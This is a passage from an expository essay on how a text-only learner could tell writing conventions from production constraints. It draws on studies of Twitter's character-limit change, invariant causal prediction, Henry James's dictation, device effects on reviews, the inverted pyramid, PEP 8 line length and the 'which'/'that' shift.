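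Dutch tweets show the same pattern. *How character limit affects language usage in tweets* (Boot, Tjong Kim Sang and colleagues, 2019) covers about 1.5 million Dutch tweets from the two weeks before the switch and the two weeks after it, all from the same 109,661 users. The share of tweets within two characters of the limit then in force fell from 4.73% before the switch to 0.48% after it.

Two years later, automated accounts and third-party apps still produced an unusual number of tweets at 140 characters in English, Arabic and Indonesian. Some of these programs were probably still cutting messages to the old length. Boot and colleagues also found a small group of Dutch tweets that outdated versions of the app still limited to 140 characters. The old limit still applied to these users, so their tweets can't show whether the pattern could survive without it.

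Mitchell, Dent and Ross (2018), in *Mo' characters mo' problems*, tried to estimate how many people were slow to adjust to Twitter's new character limit. They used English tweets from September 2017 to January 2018 (387 million according to the abstract, 540 million according to the longer text). In their model, each person writes a message of random length and, if it exceeds what they think the limit is, cuts it to a little below that limit. A week after the switch, over 5% of users still seemed to be cutting their tweets to 140 characters. The figure took at least three weeks to settle and was still falling slightly in January. But the estimate is based on an excess of tweets just under 140 characters, so it would also count a script or an outdated app that kept to the old limit as a person who was slow to adjust.

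### Shortened wording

A limit on length can also affect wording. Gligorić and colleagues (2018) tested this by comparing tweets of the same length from before and after the switch. Before it, users had shortened many of their tweets of 136 to 140 characters to fit the limit, but afterwards they had little reason to do so. The main comparison used about 12,000 pairs of English tweets, each pair from one user. To check whether style on Twitter was changing anyway, they repeated the comparison with about 9,000 pairs of tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which were too short for the limit to have affected much.

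| Average number per tweet | 136–140 characters, before | 136–140 characters, after | 91–100 characters, before | 91–100 characters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Definite articles | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "and" | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| "&" | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Contracted verbs and negations | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Missing spaces after punctuation | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

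Abbreviations fell by about a quarter in tweets near the old limit and "&" by about a third, while neither changed in shorter tweets. The limit therefore probably caused some of these short forms, but probably not all of them, unless many users were still adjusting. Definite articles became about 4% more common, so the limit had kept a few out.

Gligorić and colleagues also attribute some contractions, such as "I'm", to the limit. But contractions fell by 0.10 per tweet in the shorter tweets and by 0.09 near the limit, so this comparison doesn't support that explanation. Something else seems to have made contractions less common at every length.

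One drawback of comparing tweets of equal length is that their messages differ. Someone with a 160-character message would have cut it to 140 in October but posted it in full in December, when it would have dropped out of the comparison. An experiment can avoid this by comparing longer and shorter versions of the same message. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019), in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, gave paid online workers 60 tweets of 250 characters and asked them to shorten each one to a set length without losing important information. The workers were most likely to drop articles, adverbs, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, and most likely to keep verbs and negations. They also used more symbols such as "&" and "/", and more contractions such as "'ll". A length limit can therefore produce contractions, though the Twitter data don't show that it did.

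The three-year follow-up found similar signs that people shortened tweets to fit each limit. Conjunctions were rarer in tweets close to 140 characters before the switch to 280 than in tweets of the same length afterwards. They were also rarer than usual in tweets close to 280 characters. Verbs and negations showed no such difference at 140.

In the Dutch tweets, articles rose by 5.9% as a share of all words, conjunctions by 4.7% and prepositions by 3.9%. Boot and colleagues point out that most prepositions cannot be left out without changing the meaning, so some users had probably been leaving out information as well as words. Adjectives and adverbs became slightly less common, although the researchers had expected them to increase too. Abbreviations such as "gwn", for "gewoon" ("just"), also became less common.

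These shares are hard to interpret because the tweets had become longer. Interjections such as "haha" fell by 13% as a share of words, but the total number of words and symbols in the sample rose by 22%, so the number of interjections rose by about 6%. An abbreviation's share could also fall even if nobody stopped using it. Similarly, the reading level of English tweets rose by about half a US school grade in the study by Mitchell and colleagues, but their measure depends partly on sentence length, so it can rise just because people have room for longer sentences.

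Twitter published its own figures a year after the change. According to MarTech's *Despite 280-character expansion, short Tweets are still the norm*, "gr8" had become 36% less frequent, "b4" 13% and "sry" 5%. Statista's *One Year After Twitter Ups its Character Length* adds that use of "before" rose by 70%. The ratio of "b4" to "before" therefore fell by about half. Some of that fall may have come from people adding clauses that contain "before", rather than from people replacing "b4".

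This suggests that shortened wording became less common but did not disappear. The drop in "gr8" shows that the limit probably mattered, but the 64% that remained could have several explanations. The limit could account for part of the pattern and something else for the rest, or there could be a single cause whose effects wear off slowly.

### What stayed the same

Missing spaces after commas were slightly less common near the limit before the switch than after it, even though leaving out a space saves a character. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that people were unwilling to punctuate incorrectly to make a tweet fit. These tweets all came from Twitter's website, so a phone keyboard is unlikely to have added the spaces. This looks like a convention that people kept despite the limit, since the same people were willing to replace "and" with "&".

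The most common length also stayed the same, at between 25 and 30 characters in the three-year study. A year after the switch, the typical English tweet was 33 characters long, one fewer than before, according to *Typical tweet shorter since character length doubled*. But the average rose by 21% within two weeks in the Dutch sample, and over two years it rose by about 6% in the 20 languages compared with the three that kept the old limit. A minority of much longer tweets can raise the average without affecting what most people write.

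Mitchell and colleagues found that the general shape of the length distribution also stayed the same after the switch. On most days in both periods, the best fit was a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve. Statistical patterns in the language were also unchanged and matched those of other online media. The 140-character limit therefore did not create these regularities, but that doesn't make them conventions, since nobody expects a stranger's tweets to follow a lognormal curve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the shape comes from how people perceive and produce information, which is neither a rule of the platform nor an agreement among its users.

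### Why a pattern can outlast a constraint

Suppose a user still writes "gr8" a year after the switch. She may do it to sound like other people on Twitter, which would make it a convention. She may also have written it for so long that she does it without thinking and would continue if everyone else stopped. In that case it is a habit, even if the limit started it.

She may also be responding to a different constraint. Boot and colleagues note that people developed such abbreviations partly to save typing, and the switch did not make typing any easier. Lifting one constraint tests only that constraint, so a pattern that survives may still be imposed by the production process.

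A pattern can also fade slowly even though no individual changes how they write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who joined Twitter before the switch uses abbreviations in 20% of their tweets, and everyone who joined later uses them in 5%. The overall rate falls as the newcomers write a larger share of all tweets, reaching 12.5% when they write half.

The existing studies do little to separate these possibilities. The three-year study used a 1% sample, which contains on average 1% of any one person's tweets, so it tracks the platform as a whole rather than individual users. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people who stay for years may differ from those who leave. Boot and colleagues followed the same people, but for only two weeks after the switch. A better study would follow a fixed group of users for several years and compare them with people who joined after the switch.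 The newcomers never tweeted under the old limit, so if they write "gr8" as often as everyone else, habits left over from that limit don't explain it.

### The missing half of the experiment

Twitter changed the limit, so studies of the switch can't run the second test, which requires users' expectations of one another to change while the limit stays at 140. If users had come to regard "gr8" as childish in 2016, for example, and had stopped writing it even though the limit hadn't changed, that would have been good evidence of a convention.

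A small version of this test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could pay two groups to shorten the same tweets to 140 characters, telling one group that readers dislike abbreviations and the other that readers don't mind them. This would show whether expectations can change the wording under a fixed limit. It would not show how much expectations affected wording on Twitter in 2017, because people paid to shorten a stranger's tweet aren't trying to impress friends on the platform.

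The table gives the predictions for an abbreviation such as "gr8" if only one thing maintains it. The last column covers people who join after the limit doubles.

| What maintains the abbreviation | Limit doubled, expectations unchanged | Expectations changed, limit still 140 | Newcomers under the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 140-character limit | Goes once people notice | Stays | Do not use it |
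| A convention | Stays | Goes | Pick it up |
| A habit formed under the limit | Stays, perhaps fading slowly | Stays, at least at first | Do not use it |
| The effort of typing | Stays | Stays | Use it |

The first intervention separates the limit from the other three explanations but does not distinguish among those three. Persistence after it does not prove a convention, because the explanations in the last two rows would also produce it. The second intervention identifies the convention. If the abbreviation persists under both, the newcomers can help show whether habit or typing effort is responsible. If the limit and a convention both contribute, each intervention may only partly reduce the abbreviation's use.

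### How fast the evidence builds

A few texts produced after a limit is gone can be enough for a learner to tell a convention from a constraint, while reading more texts produced under the limit may not help at all.

Suppose the convention explanation predicts the pattern in 95% of texts written after the change, while the constraint explanation predicts it in only 30%, because some writers would produce it anyway. A learner then finds the pattern in nine of ten new texts.

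1. Each text with the pattern multiplies the odds in favour of the convention by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17.
2. Nine such texts multiply them by 3.17 nine times over, or about 32,000.
3. The text without the pattern has a probability of 0.05 under the convention and 0.70 under the constraint, so it divides the odds by 14.
4. The ten texts together favour the convention by about 2,300 to 1.

A learner who initially thought the constraint 20 times as probable as the convention would now think the convention more than 100 times as probable as the constraint. But the calculation compares only those two explanations. If a habit would also produce the pattern in 95% of texts, the same ten texts are not evidence for the convention over the habit.

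The figure of 2,300 also assumes that the texts are independent, so that under either explanation, finding the pattern in one text is no evidence about whether the next will have it. Texts by the same writer are seldom independent. Suppose each writer either always produces the pattern or never does, and that 95% and 30% are the shares of writers who do under the two explanations. If three people wrote three each of the nine regular texts and a fourth wrote the exception, the learner has evidence about only four writers. The odds are then 3.17 × 3.17 × 3.17 / 14, or about 2.3 to 1. If one person wrote all nine, the odds are 3.17/14, which favours the constraint by about 4.4 to 1. Real writers are less consistent than this, so the right figure will usually be somewhere between these results and 2,300.

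Dependence between observations also limits what the Twitter studies can show, despite their size. Gligorić and colleagues report a 6% rise in average length, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.68% to 6.64% based on 1,108 daily averages. That interval is probably too narrow, because tweets on neighbouring days tend to be alike. All 20 languages also got the new limit, the new display and the same announcement on the same day, so more tweets from that winter would do little to show which change was responsible. A second switch, on a different date and without a new display, would be more useful.

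## Does a regularity that appears in every medium have to be a convention?

Comparing media can sometimes substitute for a second switch like Twitter's. People send letters, emails and phone messages in the same week, and each medium has its own costs and limits. If a pattern turns up in all of them, it is often reasonable to conclude that no device is responsible for it. But it doesn't follow that writers keep it up on purpose, because some constraints act in every medium.

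### Finding causes by comparing environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned a related idea into a statistical method. The relation between an outcome and all its direct causes taken together should stay the same when other things change, but the relation between the outcome and something that merely goes along with it usually won't. Their method therefore compares several sets of conditions, called environments, to find relations that hold in all of them.

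Suppose, with invented numbers, that a telegraph company charges for some messages by the word and carries others free. Senders leave out articles in 80% of the charged messages and 10% of the free ones. In City A, the company charges for half the messages, and clerks mostly write those on yellow forms and the free ones on white. In City B, it charges for only a fifth, and clerks use whichever form is nearer. An investigator has the records of both cities but does not know why some messages leave out articles.

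1. List every set of possible causes, including the set with nothing in it.
2. For each set, test whether the clipped style depends on it in the same way in both cities, and reject the set if it does not.
3. Keep only the causes that belong to every surviving set.

| Possible causes | Clipped messages in City A | Clipped messages in City B | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% of all messages | 24% of all messages | No |
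| Colour of form | 73% of yellow, 17% of white | 24% of yellow, 24% of white | No |
| Charge | 80% of charged, 10% of free | 80% of charged, 10% of free | Yes |
| Charge and colour | 80% of charged, 10% of free, on either colour | 80% of charged, 10% of free, on either colour | Yes |

The charge is the only cause in both surviving sets, so it is the only one this method identifies. If we had looked only at City A, the colour of the form would have seemed a good explanation.

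If each test wrongly rejects a correct set at most 5% of the time, the method has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes. This is because the set of true causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, every cause the method reports belongs to that set. The method may still miss true causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes. With unlimited data, adding environments can lengthen the list of causes but never shorten it.

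The investigator does not need to know why the two cities differ, but the difference must not act directly on the outcome, as it would if a clerk in City B struck out articles himself. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its supposed causes. They allow an investigator to split one set of records into artificial environments, but only by something the outcome does not affect, such as an earlier event. Sorting the telegrams by length would break this rule, because leaving out articles makes a telegram shorter.

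### Why an invariant pattern need not be intended

In the telegraph example, the relation between clipped wording and price holds in both cities. The method looks for causes of any kind, so if the investigator had also recorded what senders expected of one another, those expectations would have been just another candidate cause.

A pattern that is equally common in every medium gives the method the least information. Suppose both cities charged for half their messages. Then 45% of messages would be clipped in each city, and the method would accept the empty set and identify no cause, even though the charge had the same effect as before. Similarly, a constraint that acts equally on letters, emails and novels produces a pattern that is equally common in all three.

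Human memory is a constraint of this kind. "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived" is grammatical and means that the manager hired the clerk, the clerk lost the letter, and the letter arrived. People hardly ever say such sentences or write them, on paper or on a screen. A learner that compared media would find them rare in all of them and might infer a rule against them. But even if everyone came to expect such sentences, most people would still lose track in the middle.

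A filter on the corpus can also produce a regularity in every medium. If a developer removes swearing from letters, recipes and forum posts, the learner cannot tell what the filter did by comparing them, because the same filter was applied to all three.

Many real conventions don't appear in every medium. English letters begin with "Dear" even when the writer has never met the recipient, but most text messages don't. Screenplays, unlike novels, mark an indoor scene with "INT." A learner that counted only universal patterns as conventions would exclude these, along with most of what distinguishes genres.

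What a comparison can reveal depends on what changes between the two media.

| | Writers' expectations are the same | Writers' expectations differ |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint is the same | Neither cause can explain a difference | A difference points to the expectations |
| The constraint differs | A difference points to the constraint | A difference could come from either |

Telegrams charge by the word, but people also expect letters to be more courteous, so comparing the two doesn't show whether price explains the clipped style of telegrams. Comparing charged and free telegrams between the same people would be better, because the price would change while expectations stayed roughly the same. If the free telegrams were just as clipped, the price would not be necessary for the style, though habit or a hurried sender might still explain it.

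### How many media are enough?

Peters and colleagues assume that someone has already listed the possible causes. A language model has only words and must learn which of their features matter. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method for this situation. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes a learner that builds a representation, or summary, of its input and a rule that makes predictions from that summary. The same rule must be the best possible one for that summary in every training environment. The hope is that the rule will also work in new environments.

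*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows how this can go wrong. With one training environment, every summary qualifies, because there is always some best rule for it. With several, a summary may still qualify while using features whose meaning changes between environments. Such a summary can also make fewer errors than the best one without those features, so a learner that minimizes errors will choose it.

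Suppose a learner has to judge whether a review is favourable, and two features are misleading because their connection with favourable reviews depends on the device. On phones, exclamation marks indicate a favourable review with strength 3 and emoji with strength 1. On computers, the strengths are 1 and 2. If the learner counts each emoji twice, the total is 3 + 2 = 5 on phones and 1 + 4 = 5 on computers, so the mixture looks equally reliable on both devices.

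A third device could rule out this mixture. If the strengths on tablets are 2 and 4, the total is 10 instead of 5, so the mixture no longer qualifies. In this simple additive setting, two media are never enough to rule out every mixture of two misleading features, but three usually are. In general, the number of media has to exceed the number of misleading features. The media also have to differ in new ways. A tablet whose strengths were halfway between those of phones and computers would again give a total of 5, so it would not rule out the mixture.

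Written text has thousands of features that depend on how people produced it, but at most a few dozen media. Agreement between two or three media is therefore probably weak evidence, though the problem is smaller when a learner has good reason to ignore most features.

The learner may also not know which medium each document came from. These methods treat a corpus that mixes letters, tweets and reviews without labels as a single environment. Developers can add source labels during training. Without them, a learner might guess the medium from the text, but it would then be sorting documents by features that the pattern may affect, which the method of Peters and colleagues does not allow.

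### Henry James starts to dictate

Henry James began dictating in 1896, while writing the novel *What Maisie Knew*, because of persistent wrist pain. His later novels are famous for their long, winding sentences, which many people have blamed on the dictation. His typist Theodora Bosanquet thought dictation might explain more of the change than any shift in James himself. According to his biographer Leon Edel, some friends claimed they could tell which chapter of *Maisie* was the first he dictated.

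The novel comes close to a good comparison because the author, the story and the intended readers stay the same while the method of composition changes partway through. In a 2009 conference paper, *Modes of Composition in Henry James*, David Hoover looked for a break between the chapters. He grouped them by how often they used common words, repeating the analysis with lists ranging from the 100 most frequent words to the 990 most frequent. He also plotted sentence length, word length and punctuation for each chapter.

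None of these measures changed in a way that suggested a switch to dictation. Average sentence length gradually fell over the course of the novel, whereas the popular account predicts a rise. This decline probably comes from the story, because the share of dialogue rose and James wrote shorter sentences in dialogue than in narrative.

Hoover then compared James's seven earliest novels with his eight latest and listed the words that were at least three times as frequent in one group as in the other. In works from across James's career, including some Hoover had not used to make the lists, the early words became steadily rarer and the late words steadily more common. James's vocabulary was therefore already changing while he still wrote by hand, and dictation cannot explain that earlier change.

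This is good evidence against a sudden, large effect, but it is incomplete. Hoover says readers associate the late style more with syntax than with vocabulary, and sentence length and punctuation are only crude measures of syntax. He does not say which chapter James dictated first, so he was looking for a break at any point, which is harder to find than a difference between two known groups of chapters. Dictation might also have changed James's habits over several years. Hoover calls the results preliminary, and in a later abstract, *Modes of Composition in Three Authors*, he says the wider question is still open and James may be an exception.

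A learner with James's dated novels and no biography would have found a gradual change and probably attributed it to his development as a writer, which is about right on Hoover's evidence. People who knew about the dictation were more likely to be misled, because James began dictating around the time critics say his late style began. But even if dictation didn't cause the late style, that wouldn't make it a convention, since James was not conforming to what other novelists did or expected.

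### Reviews from phones and computers

Most people find it harder to type on a phone than on a computer. *Selectively Emotional* (Melumad, Inman and Pham, 2019) examines how this affects what people write. It begins with 61,642 restaurant reviews from TripAdvisor, which recorded whether each came from a phone or a computer. Emotional words such as "love" made up 8.95% of the words in phone reviews and 8.11% in computer reviews.

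Among 1,103 users who had posted from both phones and computers, the same person's phone reviews were still more emotional, at 8.58% compared with 8.05%, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to different people preferring different devices. Ransbotham and two co-authors (2019) had earlier compared about 275,000 phone and computer reviews, including those of 673 people who had written at least four of each. They suggested that people with phones write sooner after a meal, while their feelings are fresh. Melumad and colleagues checked this with 688 reviews containing "last night", and the phone reviews were more emotional there too.

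For a firmer test, they randomly assigned students to a phone or a computer and asked them to review their last meal at the same campus dining hall. In the 68 usable reviews, emotional words made up 10.12% of the text on phones and 6.13% on computers. The phone reviews averaged 23 words and the computer reviews 40. Multiplying the averages gives about 2.4 emotional words per review on either device. This rough calculation suggests that phone users expressed about as much feeling as computer users but left out more of everything else.

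In the next experiment, 134 people recruited online wrote about their most recent restaurant meal. The experimenters again assigned the devices at random, but this time the web page accepted a review only if it had exactly the required number of words.

| Share of emotional words | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of exactly 20 words | 11.07% | 11.89% |
| Reviews of exactly 40 words | 7.76% | 8.14% |

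Once the length was fixed, the device made no detectable difference. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the phone reviews were if anything slightly less emotional. The relation between length and emotional words was similar on both devices, which is the kind of invariance that Peters and colleagues look for. Establishing this required an experiment, since strong feelings might have led people in the TripAdvisor data to write briefly, making length partly an effect of emotion. The experimenters removed that possibility by setting the length themselves.

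This invariant relation isn't obviously a convention. People with room for only a few words prioritize how they felt, perhaps because readers of reviews expect it, or because feelings are easiest to remember. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

They also leave some doubt about why people write less on phones. The student experiment varied the device while keeping the dining hall the same for everyone, and random assignment balanced the kinds of people in each group. But phones have small keyboards, and most people also accept a curt message more readily from a phone than from a desktop computer. Assigning someone to a phone therefore changes the effort of typing and possibly the norm too, so even this comparison belongs partly in the bottom right corner of the table above. Telling both groups that readers on the site expect about 40 words, and leaving them free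 to ignore this, would help separate the effect of effort from that of the norm.

A learner that read the TripAdvisor reviews without device labels would hardly notice that there were two groups, because the difference of 0.84 percentage points amounts to about one extra emotional word in every 120. It would notice that short reviews are more emotional, and might conclude that enthusiastic people don't like writing much. That conclusion would do little harm to its predictions of emotional words, because the device seems to affect them through review length, which the learner can see. The predictions could go wrong if people started dictating reviews to their phones. The same enthusiastic people might then produce longer reviews with a smaller share of emotional words, which an explanation based on personality would not predict.

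### The inverted pyramid

Newspaper reports often give the most important facts first and the least important last, an arrangement journalists call the inverted pyramid. The first sentence is typically a summary lead, which covers who did what, where and when, and why or how.

American textbooks have often traced this form to the telegraph in the Civil War. Lines were expensive and often failed, so reporters put the main facts first in case the rest did not get through. Poynter, a journalism institute, says historians argue about when the form appeared but agree that the telegraph led to it. If so, the pattern began as a process-imposed regularity.

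Errico, April and colleagues (2017) disagree in *The Evolution of the Summary News Lead*. They sampled 21 American newspapers at five-year intervals from 1860 to 1910, reading seven issues of each paper per sampled year when they could find them, and counted the stories with a summary lead. The table shows some of the results.

| Year | Stories | Summary leads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 2,043 | 2 | 0.10% |
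| 1865 | 2,002 | 0 | 0.00% |
| 1880 | 4,475 | 12 | 0.27% |
| 1890 | 6,766 | 46 | 0.68% |
| 1900 | 4,782 | 202 | 4.22% |
| 1910 | 4,689 | 517 | 11.03% |

The sample contains no examples of the form from 1865, although it should have been common during the war if failing wires had forced reporters to write this way. Its share rose sixteenfold between 1890 and 1910. Errico and colleagues attribute the rise to the growth of science and education, which they think made readers and journalists more interested in facts.

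The German media scholar Horst Pöttker also dates the change to after the war. For a chapter in *Diffusion of the News Paradigm 1850-2000* (2005), which he edited with Svennik Høyer, he studied the *New York Herald* and the *New York Times* from 1865 to 1920 and found that the share of reports in pyramid form grew sixfold. His explanation puts more weight on editors' choices. *A Century of Journalism History as Challenge* cites him for the idea that people had begun to read the news faster and more rationally, which would give editors a reason to put the essentials first regardless of how well the telegraph worked.

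The counts are strong evidence against the simplest telegraph explanation, but weaker evidence against a gradual influence. Errico and colleagues did not count a summary lead in any story shorter than five sentences, because they thought a lead needs something to follow it. They note that most Associated Press items of the period were a sentence or two long, with all the facts crammed into the first. Their rule is sensible for tracing the modern form, but it excludes the items that the cost of the telegraph would have affected most. Reporters may have learned the style from these short dispatches and only later used it for longer stories. The sociologist Michael Schudson similarly suggested that telegraphic news may have provided a model for briefer reporting.

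The case for education as the cause is no stronger than the case against the telegraph, and ruling out one cause does not establish another. Literacy and school enrolment rose over the same decades, but reporters' training, editors' preferences, the reading public and the news agencies also changed between 1865 and 1910. The telegraph stayed in use throughout. Apart from that, only the genre and, in part, the list of newspapers stayed much the same.

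A comparison within one newspaper would be more useful. On any day in 1890, some stories reached the office by wire, and local reporters brought in others on foot. The telegraph constrained only the wired stories, but both kinds had the same editor and readers. If summary leads appeared first in the wired stories and later spread to the local ones, that would support the slower version of the telegraph account. If they appeared in both at once, an editor's decision would be a more likely explanation. Errico and colleagues' yearly totals combine the two kinds of story, so they don't allow this comparison.

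A learner with these papers and their dates, but no knowledge of the telegraph, would see a form that was almost absent for thirty years and then spread quickly. It would probably conclude that journalists were copying a fashion from one another. That is closer to Pöttker's view than to the textbooks', though the learner could not tell whether the first writers to adopt the form were trying to save words. Without the dates, it would know only that some reports have summary leads and others do not.

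Reporters no longer depend on the telegraph, so more recent news offers a rough test of whether the inverted pyramid needs it. Birkner and Keute (2026), in *Is Digitization Turning the Inverted Pyramid Upside Down?*, used software to check whether German news articles from 1924 to 2024 said what happened, who was involved, when and where near the beginning. They also interviewed journalists of three generations. The structure remained stable through the twentieth century, under very different political regimes, and so did journalists' ideas of how to build a report. Even if the telegraph started the form, it was not sustaining it by the end of the century.

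The journalists' shared idea of a proper report suggests that the inverted pyramid is a convention, but limited space in printed newspapers also favoured it, because an editor could cut a story from the bottom without losing the main facts. Websites don't have that limit, and Birkner and Keute find that the form's dominance has begun to fluctuate in the digital era. They attribute this to a changing media environment and probably to new online business models, though it is also what we would expect if limited space had helped to maintain the form. Publishers that earn money by keeping readers on the page have a reason to hold back the main fact, so the move online removed a constraint and added an incentive at about the same time.

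## How far do style guides, usage commentary and corrections show what writers intended?

The textbooks that trace the inverted pyramid to the telegraph also teach students to use it. This instruction is good evidence that journalists consider it the proper form for a report, but the origin story is much weaker evidence of how it began.

Both are examples of metalinguistic text, or text about how to write, as are style guides, usage notes, editors' corrections and readers' complaints. Such text can state the cause of a regularity when the cause isn't clear from the regularity itself. It is part of the corpus, so a text-only learner has some access to it. A language model's training data may include thousands of letters without accents, and also the memo in which a manager told the staff to leave the accents out.

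### A rule as a measurement

A written rule is a noisy measurement of the norm that people actually keep. It can mislead in several ways:

- People may not follow the rule. Teachers used to tell pupils never to end a sentence with a preposition, but good writers often do.
- People may follow a rule that nobody states. English writers put "salt and pepper" in that order, and few style guides bother to tell them to.
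- A device may have required the rule. A manual might tell typists to use a small l for the numeral 1, and a reader who didn't know about the missing key could take this for a matter of taste.
- The rule may come with a false account of its origin, as with the telegraph.

A prohibition is some evidence that people had an alternative, because people rarely forbid what nobody does. If a memo tells staff to leave accents out, some of them were probably typing accents, so the keyboard must have allowed it. But the memo may not include the manager's reason. She may have disliked accents, or she may have seen an accented name printed as "Zo?" on an envelope.

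Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has written down a rule for 60% of conventions and 30% of forced patterns. Finding a rule doubles the odds that a pattern is a convention. If a learner had put the probability that the missing accents were house style at 40%, it would raise that to 57%. With the penalties in the original accent example, the learner should leave accents out only if the probability is above 75%, so this memo wouldn't change what it types. A memo that gave a true reason for the missing accents could settle whether they were house style.

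### The 79-character limit

The line-length limit in the earlier example is a real rule from *PEP 8*, the style guide for the Python programming language (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001). The rule is "Limit all lines to a maximum of 79 characters", with a stricter maximum of 72 for comments and documentation. Teams that prefer longer lines may agree on a limit of up to 99 for their code, but Python's standard library keeps to 79.

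Van Rossum and colleagues give reasons that mostly concern how code looks on a screen:

- With narrow windows, a programmer can have several files open side by side. Code review tools also show two versions of a file in adjacent columns.
- Most tools wrap long lines in a way that disrupts the visual structure of the code, and some web-based tools may not wrap them at all.
- Lines of 79 characters fit in a window 80 characters wide, even if the software puts a marker in the last column when it wraps a line.

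These reasons combine a preference about reading with facts about software. Even the choice of 79 over 80 accounts for a quirk in some editors.

The section on line length doesn't explain why anyone's window would be 80 characters wide. The usual explanation is old equipment, since IBM introduced a punched card with 80 columns in 1928 and many later terminals displayed 80 characters on a line. Trey Hunner (2017), in *Craft Your Python Like Poetry*, notes that punch cards, teletypes and 80-column terminals no longer restrict programmers, and that his laptop fits about 200 characters on a line. He calls the present limit "human-imposed" and defends it.

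Other programmers disagree about how much of the old constraint remains. Rustom Mody had called the limit a relic of the days when terminals showed 24 lines of 80 characters. In a mailing-list message also titled *PEP 8*, Mody (2014) replied to someone who had defended the limit on grounds of readability. He accepted that readability sets a soft limit on line length, but added that the mailing list itself would fold lines of code longer than 65 characters at unpredictable points.

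This history comes close to a release test, because the rule has outlasted the cards and most of the terminals. The University of Chicago's *Python Style Guide* tells students to keep lines to 80 characters and notes that most standard guides still set that limit despite the size of modern screens. The old equipment therefore no longer maintains the rule, though it may well explain the number. But the test is incomplete, because programmers still use narrow windows and tools that wrap lines badly.

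PEP 8 shows that Python's developers treat line length as something people can decide. A team could not get around a terminal that displayed only 80 characters by agreeing to longer lines. PEP 8 doesn't show how many programmers keep to the limit, or why any particular file has short lines. Imperial College London's course notes, *Line length*, recommend 79 characters but warn that the teachers have no time to count them and will reprimand students only for lines that are obviously too long, perhaps 100 characters. A learner that took 79 to be the norm in that classroom would be right about the recommendation but wrong about what the teachers enforce.

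Software now does much of the work of enforcing style rules. A style checker reports long lines, while a formatter rewrites the code to shorten them. A *Python Style Guide* on the programmer Martin Thoma's website explains that adding the comment "# noqa" to a line turns off certain checks there. That comment is useful evidence because it shows that somebody encountered a rule and overrode it.

Formatters usually leave no such trace. Black, a popular formatter for Python, aims for lines of at most 88 characters unless someone changes the setting. If a project's lines stop at 88, this default is probably the cause, and the programmers may never have discussed line length. If they stop at 79, a formatter, a checker or careful programmers could be responsible. A settings file stored with the code would often help distinguish these explanations, though it might not show whether the programmers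 cared about line length.

One rule in PEP 8 also changed. For decades, the recommended style was to break a long formula after an operator such as a plus sign. Van Rossum and colleagues now suggest breaking before the operator in new code, because this makes it easier to match operators with the numbers they apply to. Python accepts either, so the revision changed what programmers expected of one another without changing what the language allowed. Twitter's switch could not provide this half of the experiment. Dated files from before and after the revision could show whether programmers followed the new advice, provided that a formatter had not moved the operators.

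### "Which" and "that"

Linguists have studied the effect of one rule in much more detail. Many American style guides recommend "that" for restrictive clauses, which identify the thing being described, and keep "which" for clauses that only add information. An editor following this rule would change "the book which I bought" to "the book that I bought", but would leave "my car, which is black" unchanged.

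Hinrichs, Szmrecsanyi and Bohmann (2015) examined 16,868 restrictive relative clauses about inanimate things in four matched collections of published writing, each about a million words long. One British and one American collection came from 1961, and one of each from the early 1990s. The researchers found a massive shift from "which" to "that", led by American English. They counted only clauses where the writer could have used either word. This matters because several kinds of relative clause became less common during the twentieth century, as Language Log's *Which-hunting* shows, so "which" could have become rarer even if nobody preferred "that".

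They used logistic regression to look for causes. This method estimates how each feature of a text changes the odds of a particular word when the other features stay the same. *Sacred That and Wicked Which* (Bohmann and Schultz, 2011) describes an earlier version of the analysis, with 17,257 clauses. Its features included the date, country and genre of the text and the length of the clause. By 1991, "which" was by far the least common option in American English, behind "that" and no pronoun. British writers had moved in the same direction much more slowly.

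Bohmann and Schultz also measured whether each text followed other common rules. If people used "that" because style guides told them to, they might also avoid the passive voice and sentences that end with prepositions. But "that" is more common in speech, so it could spread just because writing was becoming less formal.

| Texts that prefer "that" should have | If writers follow style guides | If writing is becoming more like speech | Result |
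|---|---|---|---|
| Passive verbs | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Prepositions at the end | Fewer | More | More |

Both explanations predict fewer passives, so only the prepositions help to distinguish them, and that evidence favours the informality explanation. The prepositions were also the strongest predictor in the model. Bohmann and Schultz suggest that the rule about prepositions may be dying out, in which case someone who follows modern guides might ignore it. Even so, the result counts against the view that a general respect for rules caused the change.

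The published study similarly found that the preference for "that" went with avoiding the passive but not with following the other rules. Those rules, listed in an earlier conference abstract by Hinrichs and Szmrecsanyi, *Which-hunting and the Standard English relative clause*, concern prepositions, split infinitives and the choice between "shall" and "will". Hinrichs and colleagues conclude that writing was becoming more like speech, and that American English led this change and institutions supported it. According to a press release, *Which-hunting and the hegemony of style guides* (2015), the study shows that prescriptive rules work best when they recommend the less formal option. One successful rule is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it seems plausible that people more readily obey a rule in writing when they already follow it in speech.

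### Writers, editors or software?

The four collections contain only published text, so they can't show who chose "that". *Scientific American* provides a clearer case. The linguist Arne Olofsson and his students counted the magazine's relative pronouns for *Half a century of relative monitoring*. In restrictive clauses such as "a book which is interesting", where the pronoun is the subject and refers to a thing, the magazine used "which" 61% of the time in both December 1958 and January 1959, but less than 5% of the time by the first issue of 1960.

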